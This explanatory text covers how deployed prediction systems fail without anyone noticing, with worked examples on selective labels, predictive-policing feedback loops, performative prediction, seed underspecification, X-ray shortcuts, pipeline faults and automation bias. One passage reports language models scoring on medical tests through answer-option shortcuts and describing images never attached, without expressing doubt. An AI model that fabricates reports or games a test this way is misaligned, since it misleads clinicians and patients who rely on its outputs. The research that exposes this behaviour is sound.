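Theory alone cannot establish how often real systems have these problems or how severe they are. The access figure of 0.7 was invented, and estimating the real one requires a measure of illness that does not come from billing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice, because their results depend on it. Wang and colleagues closely examined eight real systems and found at least partial evidence of both target mismatch and distribution shift in all of them. But they chose those systems for their importance and because enough documents existed, so the result does not show how common these problems are across deployed systems. Partial evidence of a shift also does not establish how many decisions it changed.

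## What theory says about decisions whose results are never seen

A system with the right target and representative data can still go wrong for years if nobody finds out how its decisions turned out, because its errors go uncorrected. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil popularized this argument in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A shop can see from its sales figures that its recommendations are failing, but a school district that dismisses a good teacher because of a low score doesn't see how well she would have taught the next class.

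Missing feedback covers four situations, and they need different remedies:

- *Nobody records the outcome.* Software sorts patients' messages by urgency, and no one checks later whether the order was right.
- *The outcome exists only for some decisions.* A lender learns whether borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.
- *The outcome arrives late.* A two-year loan can go bad in its last month.
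- *Someone knows the outcome but cannot correct the system.* A woman knows that her credit file contains another person's debt, and the application form has no box for saying so.

If nobody records outcomes, every error rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the records. Checking a small random sample narrows that range a lot. If doctors reread 200 randomly chosen messages out of 20,000 and find 20 in the wrong place, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. This takes some of the doctors' time, and it only works if they can recognise a wrong decision afterwards.

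Late outcomes can mislead as well as delay. Suppose a lender grants 600 two-year loans a month, 10% of borrowers default, and the defaults are spread evenly over the two years. A new version of its score then doubles the default rate to 20%. Six months later, only a quarter of the defaults on the first new loans have happened, so the lender sees a rate of 5%. An analyst who compares this with the usual 10% on finished loans will conclude that the new version halved defaults. The right comparison is with old loans at the same age, which had a rate of 2.5%. If the lender insists on waiting for finished loans, it will have granted 14,400 under the new version before the first month's batch is complete. It could watch for missed payments instead, but a missed payment is only a proxy for default. (Some companies have published how long they took to detect faults in their AI services, which a later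 section covers.)

In the fourth situation, the information exists but doesn't reach anyone who can act on it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that a loan applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in her file, but may have no equivalent opportunity when software handles the application. People who notice that an agency has misapplied its benefit rules may face the same problem when software has replaced the caseworkers, and official inquiries into benefit systems describe appeals that failed. An agency that learns only from complaints will also hear about wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because people who are wrongly approved have no reason to complain.

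### What a lender can know about the people it refused

The second situation, selective labels, has the most developed theory. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation is difficult because the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, 600 get loans, and 10% of those 600 default. That makes 60 known defaults. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants would be 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If all of them would have defaulted, it would be 460 in 1,000, or 46%. In general, with π for the share of applicants who get loans and p for the default rate among them,

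πp ≤ default rate for all applicants ≤ πp + (1 − π)

The width of this range is 1 − π, the share of people refused. A bank with a million applicants and the same approval rate would still have a range 40 percentage points wide, because more records of the same kind add no information about the people missing from them.

Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, and half of those are "yes". A model that always predicts "no" and one that always predicts "yes" are then each right in half of the known cases. Mansouri compares the models by their average loss over the half of all cases where each does worst, counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first model's loss is 0.25 and the second's is 1, and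 the losses are reversed if every hidden outcome is "yes".

Two models can sometimes still be compared. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows that bounding the difference between them directly works better than calculating a separate range for each, since both are judged against the same hidden outcomes. Suppose two credit models agree about 350 of the 400 refused applicants. On those 350 they are either both right or both wrong, so only the other 50 can change the comparison. If one model made 60 fewer errors among the 600 borrowers, it makes fewer errors overall, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

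Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, get a similar result for discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a fairer procedure would have worked as well. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close two groups' acceptance rates are. For some systems in use, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are. For other systems, the records are not enough to determine whether such an alternative exists. They also warn that accuracy may be overstated when it is calculated only from observed outcomes, as it normally would be in a company's regulatory documents.

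### Three ways to narrow the range, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to approve at random some people who would otherwise be refused. If the bank lends to 40 of the 400 refused applicants and 12 default, it can estimate a default rate of 30% for the whole refused group and 18% for all applicants. Because the sample is small, the 18% estimate is still uncertain by about 6 points either way, but that is far better than a range of 40 points. The bank loses money on the 12 bad loans, less the interest the other 28 borrowers pay, and it can budget for that loss. But a court can hardly release defendants at random when judges think they are dangerous, and a hospital cannot withhold a treatment it knows to work.

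Sometimes chance has already done part of the job, because officials differ in how strict they are. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction that uses these differences. Suppose the bank assigns applications at random to two loan officers, and each handles 1,000:

| | Approved | Defaults among approved | Possible default rate for all applicants |
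|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 600 | 60 | 6% to 46% |
| Lenient officer | 800 | 112 | 11.2% to 31.2% |

The lenient officer's records already narrow the range, because only 200 outcomes are hidden. To test a model, the bank takes the lenient officer's 800 borrowers and removes the 200 that the model rates riskiest. If 45 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer, who approved the same number and had 60 defaults. The comparison requires no guesses about hidden outcomes, and it holds even if the officers relied on impressions they never wrote down. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges in a 2018 study of bail decisions.

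The method requires applications to be assigned to officers randomly or nearly randomly, a condition that fails if the bank sends difficult ones to its most experienced officer. It also cannot test a model at a higher approval rate than the most lenient officer's, and it provides no information about applicants whom everybody refuses. Many other methods need overlap, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls "rarely reasonable" to assume under selective labels, because the cases that officials find easiest to refuse never appear in the records.

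Comparing the two officers' totals gives the default rate of borderline applicants only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. In that case, the lenient officer's 200 extra approvals and 52 extra defaults would imply a rate of 26%. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* constructs a case in which this kind of reasoning fails. Three judges each decide whether 1,000 people are liable for negligence, and 600 of the 1,000 really were negligent. The judge who holds the most people liable, 59%, is right about 570 of them and wrong about 20. The judge who holds the fewest liable, 51%, is right about 330 and wrong about 180. The first judge looks stricter but is in fact more accurate, and the difference between their totals does not describe any group of borderline defendants.

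Inconsistency among officials is useful to anyone who wants to learn from their decisions. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes this point with a model of hiring. In the model, an algorithm trained on past decisions can remove their biases only if the decisions were noisy enough that some unlikely candidates got through. Otherwise it copies the biases or makes them worse. Replacing inconsistent officials with one fixed cut-off therefore removes variation that someone could have used to check the new system.

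A third approach is to state an assumption about the hidden cases and calculate what follows. Mansouri limits how far the odds of the outcome may differ between hidden and observed people with the same file. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) If the limit is a factor Γ and the observed rate is p, the hidden rate must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

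If all the bank's applicants had the same file, the results would be these:

| Assumption about refused applicants | Default rate for all applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| They are at least as likely to default as borrowers | 10% to 46% |
| Their odds differ from borrowers' by at most a factor of 5 | 6.9% to 20.3% |
| Their odds differ by at most a factor of 2 | 8.1% to 13.3% |
| They default at the same rate as borrowers | 10% |

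This costs no money, but nobody can tell from the bank's records which row is right. The last row is the most convenient. Its more general form, which is also the most common assumption, is that people with identical files have the same chance of the outcome whether or not they were approved. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Like the corrections for past nurse visits, it fails if officials acted on something that the file leaves out, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are then misleading and predictions inaccurate. Some datasets rest on the worse assumption that a missing outcome means no. If 20% of patients in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the records will show rates of 16% and 8%, and a model trained on them will wrongly predict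 that the second group is healthier.

Sometimes the hidden outcome exists in another organisation's files, such as those of a second hospital. Mansouri ranks these outcomes for lookup, putting first those that are most uncertain and would change the model's loss the most, relative to the cost of finding out. In a test on loans whose repayment was known but deliberately hidden, looking up about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median 61% of the ambiguity about large errors, compared with 16% when the same number were looked up at random. The calculation still depends on the chosen Γ. The method is also of limited help to the bank, because a loan that nobody granted has no repayment record.

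### Police patrols and the urn model

In the cases so far, the hidden outcomes stay fixed while someone tries to estimate them. But when a system retrains on the results of its own decisions, its early choices determine what it can learn later. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that sends police officers to places where it predicts crime. The paper models the process with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

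One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the share of red balls is the system's current estimate of A's share of the crime. Each day works as follows:

1. The system draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the system adds another ball of the same colour. If not, nothing changes.

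The officer never sees what happened in the other area that day. The aim is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value rather than at one half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with three red balls and one black one, the final share averages 75%. The system never detects that the crime rates are equal, because early luck or lopsided old records send the officer to one area more often, and the officer then finds more crime there.

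Now let the rates differ, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B. Write n for the number of balls and λ for the crime rate. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The chance that the next ball added is B's is 52.4% when the urn is evenly split and 81.5% when B has 80% of the balls. Because this chance always exceeds B's present share, that share drifts upwards, and Ensign and colleagues show that it ends at 100% instead of the correct 52.4%.

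This result describes the very long run, which is remote when the rates are this close. Ignoring chance, B's balls grow as the 1.1th power of A's, so A's balls would have to increase by a factor of more than three billion for an even split to become nine to one in B's favor. Over any period that a police force would care about, the starting records and luck matter more than the difference in rates. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart or when the system discards old records.

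To get more realistic numbers, Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled in 2016. They filled the urn with one ball for each past incident, which gave 609 balls to the area with the most incidents and 379 to the area with the second most. For the true crime rates, they used estimates of drug use based on health surveys, which came to 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. At those rates, the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1% chance of being removed after every round, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first area. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial product that several American cities used, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the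 right share.

Real systems also use crimes that residents report, and these reports don't depend on where the officer went. When the urn model weights reported and discovered incidents equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first area about 60% of the patrols. This is more than the correct share of 56.7%, but far less than the 100% that the model reaches without reports.

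Their correction is to discard some records. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose each visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either area. In 100 days the officer discovers about nine crimes in A and one in B, and after the deletions an average of 0.9 crimes remains for each area. The method is related to the weighting described earlier for unvisited patients. In the simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

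The correction works only if every area gets some patrols. If the software always chose the area with the higher estimate, reweighting could not recover what happened in the other one. The model also assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is, and that patrols don't deter any. Ensign and colleagues call the assumption about proportionality crucial. They cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and concede that their remedy might then fail. If residents of one area rarely call the police, the corrected system will learn the wrong rates. The simulations show that the loop can occur in software of this kind, but they don't measure how much it distorted any police force's actual patrols.

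### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, the true crime rates stay fixed, but predictions often change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They give the example of a bank that charges high interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. They also study what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on a population that the model has changed.

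Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. Two kinds of model then need to be kept apart:

- A *stable* model has the lowest average loss on the population that it produces itself. Retraining it gives the same model back.
- The *best* model has the lowest loss when every candidate is judged on the population that the candidate would produce.

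The stable model θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over the fixed distribution D(θ_S), whereas the best model minimises the average over D(θ), which changes with θ.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example carries over to a lender with very risky customers, half of whom have a late payment on file. The bank predicts a default rate of 50% + s for customers with a late payment and 50% − s for the rest, and sets interest rates to match. The actual default rates then become 60% + 0.3s and 40% − 0.3s. Before the bank makes any predictions, s is 10 points. After it acts on those predictions, 63% of the late-payment group default, so retraining moves s to 13. The next rounds give 13.9 and 14.2, and s settles at 14.3. The model is then stable, because the bank predicts that 64.3% of the late-payment group will default and 64.3% do.

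The best model, meaning the one with the lowest predictive error, has s = 25. It predicts 75% for customers with a late payment, of whom 67.5% then default. Its average squared error is 0.225, against 0.230 for the stable model, because its exaggerated forecasts move default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. More of the customers with a late payment default under this model, which few people would consider an improvement.

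Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how much the population changes when the model changes by a given amount. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the settings change, so a high value means the loss has a clear lowest point. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the settings or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.2, β = 2 and γ = 1, that factor is 0.4, so after five rounds at most about 1% of the original distance remains.

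If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues construct counterexamples for each of the three requirements. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more and always 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A route planner could behave like this if drivers fill a road it reports as clear, then avoid the road once it reports a jam. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that retraining is not guaranteed to settle without the condition, which is a weaker claim than saying it must fail.

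Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that when the loss is strongly convex, a stable model and the best one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how steeply the loss changes with the data. The two models are therefore close if L and ε are small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining converges, but the stable model is the worst of all the available ones. The two results are compatible because the bound can be too large to rule out much. A company whose model stops changing between retrainings may have reached such a point.

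*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops ways to measure the uncertainty in an estimate of the stable model, and to combine a few cases that have known outcomes with many that don't. These methods help an organisation work out which model retraining will settle on, but not decide whether that model is the one it wants.

Several of the conditions are doubtful in practice. Nobody knows ε before using a model, and estimating it afterwards means trying out different models on real people. Neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population. Borrowers who learn over the years how a score works, or a recession in the middle of the process, would violate that assumption. The guarantee for finite data requires exponentially more records per round as the number of recorded variables grows.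 The theory is most useful for showing that retraining on fresh data, the usual answer to distribution shift, can settle on a bad model or keep cycling between models. The same kind of feedback loop can arise when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings.

### When a correct warning looks false

Performative effects can also be the purpose of a prediction. A hospital warns nurses about a patient so that they can prevent the predicted outcome. When they succeed, the warning looks like a false alarm, as with the home visits. This problem is known as the treatment paradox. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that it arises because developers fitted the model to patients who had not received the treatment that the model now triggers.

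The invented readmission score, which flagged 240 of 1,000 patients and missed 40 who returned, shows how large the distortion can be.

| Returns that visits prevent among flagged patients | Flagged patients who return | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 240 | 25% | 60% |
| One in five | 48 of 240 | 20% | 55% |
| Four in five | 12 of 240 | 5% | 23% |

In the last row, flagged patients return slightly less often than the others, 5.3% of whom come back. The score looks worse as the visits become more effective, and an auditor looking at this row would conclude that the score is no better than guessing. If the hospital then dropped the score, 48 more patients in every 1,000 would return.

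The opposite error, the self-fulfilling prophecy, is more dangerous. Suppose 100 patients have a poor outlook and 100 a good one, and all receive a demanding treatment. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second die. A new model correctly identifies the first group as high-risk, so doctors spare them the treatment. Deaths in that group rise from 50 to 70. The model's AUROC also rises, from 0.66 to 0.75, because the groups' outcomes are now further apart. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows exactly which models can do harm in this way while still ranking patients well, and finds that a fall in ranking performance after installation may be a sign of benefit. Hospitals that withdraw a model when its AUROC drops and keep it when the AUROC holds up could therefore remove helpful models and keep harmful ones.

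Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, does not solve the problem. The same paper proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after installation is useless for decisions, because it has not changed the data. If 40% of patients with a certain score fell ill before installation, and 40% still do, the warnings have not prevented any illness in that group. This conclusion applies only to the predicted outcome. A score could still benefit patients by letting doctors stop a painful treatment without changing how many fall ill.

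How hard it is to monitor such a model depends on how treatment changed when the hospital installed it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes four situations, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the treatment is new and only some flagged patients get it, so the hospital can judge the warnings by what happens to the flagged patients who don't. This assumes that staff did not choose the sickest patients for treatment. In the second, the model promotes an existing treatment, and everyone who would have received it before still does. In the third, some of those patients no longer receive it. In the fourth, patients without a warning also start to receive the treatment, perhaps because medical standards changed or the hospital installed a second tool.

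Intensive care is probably one of the harder settings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that intensive care models typically predict conditions that doctors can alter between the prediction and the outcome. A hospital could get a clean comparison by withholding a random share of the warnings, with the same kind of drawback as the bank's random loans. Doctors may refuse to do that with a tool they trust, so the easiest time to ask them is when the tool is first introduced and nobody yet knows whether it helps.

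## Controlled experiments on models, faults and human reviewers

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same and measure the difference. This identifies causes more reliably than studying records from a working hospital or office, where many things change at once. But the researchers choose the fault and the setting, which may not resemble ordinary use.

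### Retraining a model with a different random seed

A neural network usually starts training from random numbers, with its training examples shuffled, and a setting called the random seed determines both the numbers and the order. Engineers often treat the seed as unimportant because retraining with a different one gives nearly the same score on records held back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether models that differ only in their seed are interchangeable.

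They trained the same kind of model many times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor choice, and checked that the ordinary test scores were almost equal. Then they stress-tested every version on inputs that differ from the training data in a way that matters in use. If all versions got worse by the same amount, the training data probably favored the wrong pattern every time. If some got much worse than others, the data must not have determined which pattern the model learned. This is the underspecification mentioned earlier, which the ordinary test cannot detect.

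Fifty versions of a standard image classifier recognised an average of 75.9% of ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated copies. Pairs of versions disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a set that showed objects in unusual settings.

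The medical example used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 American patients. Doctors tend to order extra blood tests at odd hours for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test reflects the doctor's suspicions as well as the state of the patient's kidneys. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood results not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The 15 versions of the model had scored within about two points of each other on the original records, but their scores fell and spread out on the altered ones. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary records, so the model did not need them.

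Newer models still have this problem, although more varied training data can reduce it. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on 460 hours of clean recordings, using six random seeds. The word error rate varied between seeds by 0.04 points on new recordings of the same kind and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the clean recordings had the highest on Common Voice. Increasing the clean training data from 100 to 460 hours made the models' unfairness scores vary more between seeds. Expanding it to 960 hours with more varied recordings reduced that variation but did not eliminate it.

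Fairness audits usually test a single trained model. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across random seeds, but the margin of error an auditor would normally report for one model was only 1.76 points wide. Two developers could therefore use the same training procedure and get different audit results by chance.

The random values from which a model starts training can change an individual patient's diagnosis. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50. The models in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Nearly all the models in a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the share of images that got different diagnoses from different models ranged from 1.2% for one set of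 blood-cell pictures to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. Larger networks gave more consistent answers where they were also more accurate. The researchers recommend running several models and sending the cases on which they disagree to an expert. This helps only with errors the models do not share, and some images were misclassified by all 50 models.

Larger language models may also be more consistent across training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. The study compared the models' next-word probabilities, which agreed least for rare words. Agreement on these probabilities does not guarantee agreement on an unfamiliar task.

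### How an X-ray model used the hospital as a clue

With underspecification, chance determines which pattern a model learns, but sometimes the training data favour the wrong one. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that predicts the answer in its training data but is not part of what it should detect. The best-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018).

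A study of pneumonia detection used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

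The 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals in the training data. The same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when tested on each separately. The combined score was higher because 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from the NIH, so identifying the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

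When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but the network could also identify the hospital from most individual parts of an NIH image alone.

Being able to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model used that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses this distinction and recommends changing the suspected clue while keeping the medical content the same. In a similar, earlier experiment, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

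| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from the two | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the model did equally well at the familiar sites and in Indiana. As the hospital became more informative, the model scored higher at the familiar sites but not in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance, but the gaps between the two columns in the unbalanced rows are too large to be explained that way. The experiment does not explain every drop in accuracy between hospitals. The three sites also labelled their images differently, and Mount Sinai's method counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia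 as a possibility.

External validation exposed this shortcut because Indiana's images lacked the clue, but it would not expose a shortcut present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for models that detect the condition. A model that relies on the drain could do well at every hospital that tests it on old images and still miss patients who have not yet had a drain inserted, the group that most needs detection.

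Removing a shortcut is harder than finding one. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, trained a network to remove signs of where an image came from. This reduced how often a simple test could identify the site from 99% to 85% (guessing would give 50%), but it did not reliably improve accuracy on a separate collection. Training the network on unlabelled X-rays from two sites helped much more, raising the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78.

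General-purpose models that accept images can also rely on shortcuts, often in the wording of a test. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, chose 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without pictures, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, which suggests that the familiar combination of options was the clue. With pictures, its score rose to 90.9%, so it was also using the images.

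Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, it outscored the leading image models of the time and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. That result mainly shows a flaw in the test, but another shows a danger to patients. When asked about an image that wasn't attached, leading models described one anyway more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. If an upload fails in a clinic, such a model can produce a normal-looking report on a scan it never received.

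### Breaking a data pipeline on purpose

A failed upload is an example of a pipeline fault, an error in the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. Researchers can introduce such faults deliberately and measure how much worse the model becomes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use this method to determine how well a model is currently performing and which fault to repair first, both of which an engineer has to judge before any outcomes arrive.

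The running example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week the records show much less listening, which could have either of two causes that look the same in the model's inputs. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case the cancellation rate has not changed but the model's predictions are wrong.

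Leest and colleagues first showed the effect of an engineer assuming the wrong explanation. They simulated each change and compared three ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Assume the population changed | Assume only the records changed |
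|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The middle method is the reweighting described earlier for covariate shift. It worked very well when its assumption held, but did worse than no correction when the records were faulty. When both changes occurred together, each of the two corrections did worse than no correction.

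Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old records whose outcomes are known:

1. Take a batch of old records with outcomes and a batch of new records without them.
2. Use the pipeline's logs to find which steps have changed, such as how often matching fails or how old the stored listening totals are.
3. Damage the old records in the same way. If the new batch lacks the age of 60% of users, delete ages from the old batch until the same share is missing, and fill the gaps with the same default value.
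4. Compare the two populations using only the columns that the fault did not touch, and reweight the old records to match the new population.
5. Run the model on the damaged, reweighted records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This estimates how well it is doing now.
6. Repeat the test with one fault undone. The difference estimates what repairing that fault would gain.

They tested this on 12 public benchmark datasets and on records of music subscriptions, trips and loans, with six kinds of fault. When data were missing from the subscription records, assuming that the old accuracy still held gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced the error to 4.9 points, and the full method reduced it to 3.0. The full method was usually the best, but for the F1 score on loans with missing data, assuming no change came closest.

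Missing data changed accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on the benchmark datasets and 2.6 on the loan data. Altered codes and scales changed it by 1.3 points on the benchmarks and 5.5 on the loan data. In all four cases, the method estimated the gain from repairing the fault with an error of less than a point.

In a simulated 12-week run of the subscription model, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, and five faults developed during the run. In week 6, matching to user profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little, while a change in how the software coded payment types did more damage. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening totals with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score. The method also failed to detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.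 Leest and colleagues do not establish the cause, but concept shift would produce such a drop.

The datasets were real but the faults were simulated, which the researchers acknowledge made the task easier. They deleted values at random, whereas a real fault may affect one clinic or one type of customer. In the main tests, they also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. Finding the fault can be the hardest part, however. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, a changed drug code went unnoticed for more than three years. A further test included four simultaneous faults and left some undiscovered. The estimates got worse as more faults stayed hidden, though knowing about some of them still helped. None of the tests covered a fault that engineers had mistaken for a different one.

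### People who check a system's advice

Organisations often rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. People are poor at predicting whether they will do this. In a study of pilots, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

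Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw the answer of an assistant built on a language model, together with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts allow a fuller breakdown:

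| Physician's first answer | Assistant's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians who had been right gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the assistant was wrong. They made the opposite mistake about as often, failing to adopt the assistant's answer in 36% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong.

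Whether the review worked depends on the comparison. The physicians scored almost 12 points higher with the assistant than without it. But the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about 5 points higher still by accepting all its answers. They corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right. Multiple-choice questions probably suit the assistant better than clinical work would, and a reviewer may add more where the system is weaker.

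When the assistant was wrong, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support in its sources. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random, so this does not prove that citations caused the difference. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in them.

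Assigning wrong advice at random gives firmer evidence that the advice causes the errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect. It also cites work in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Showing reviewers a system's reasoning therefore does not reliably help them catch its mistakes.

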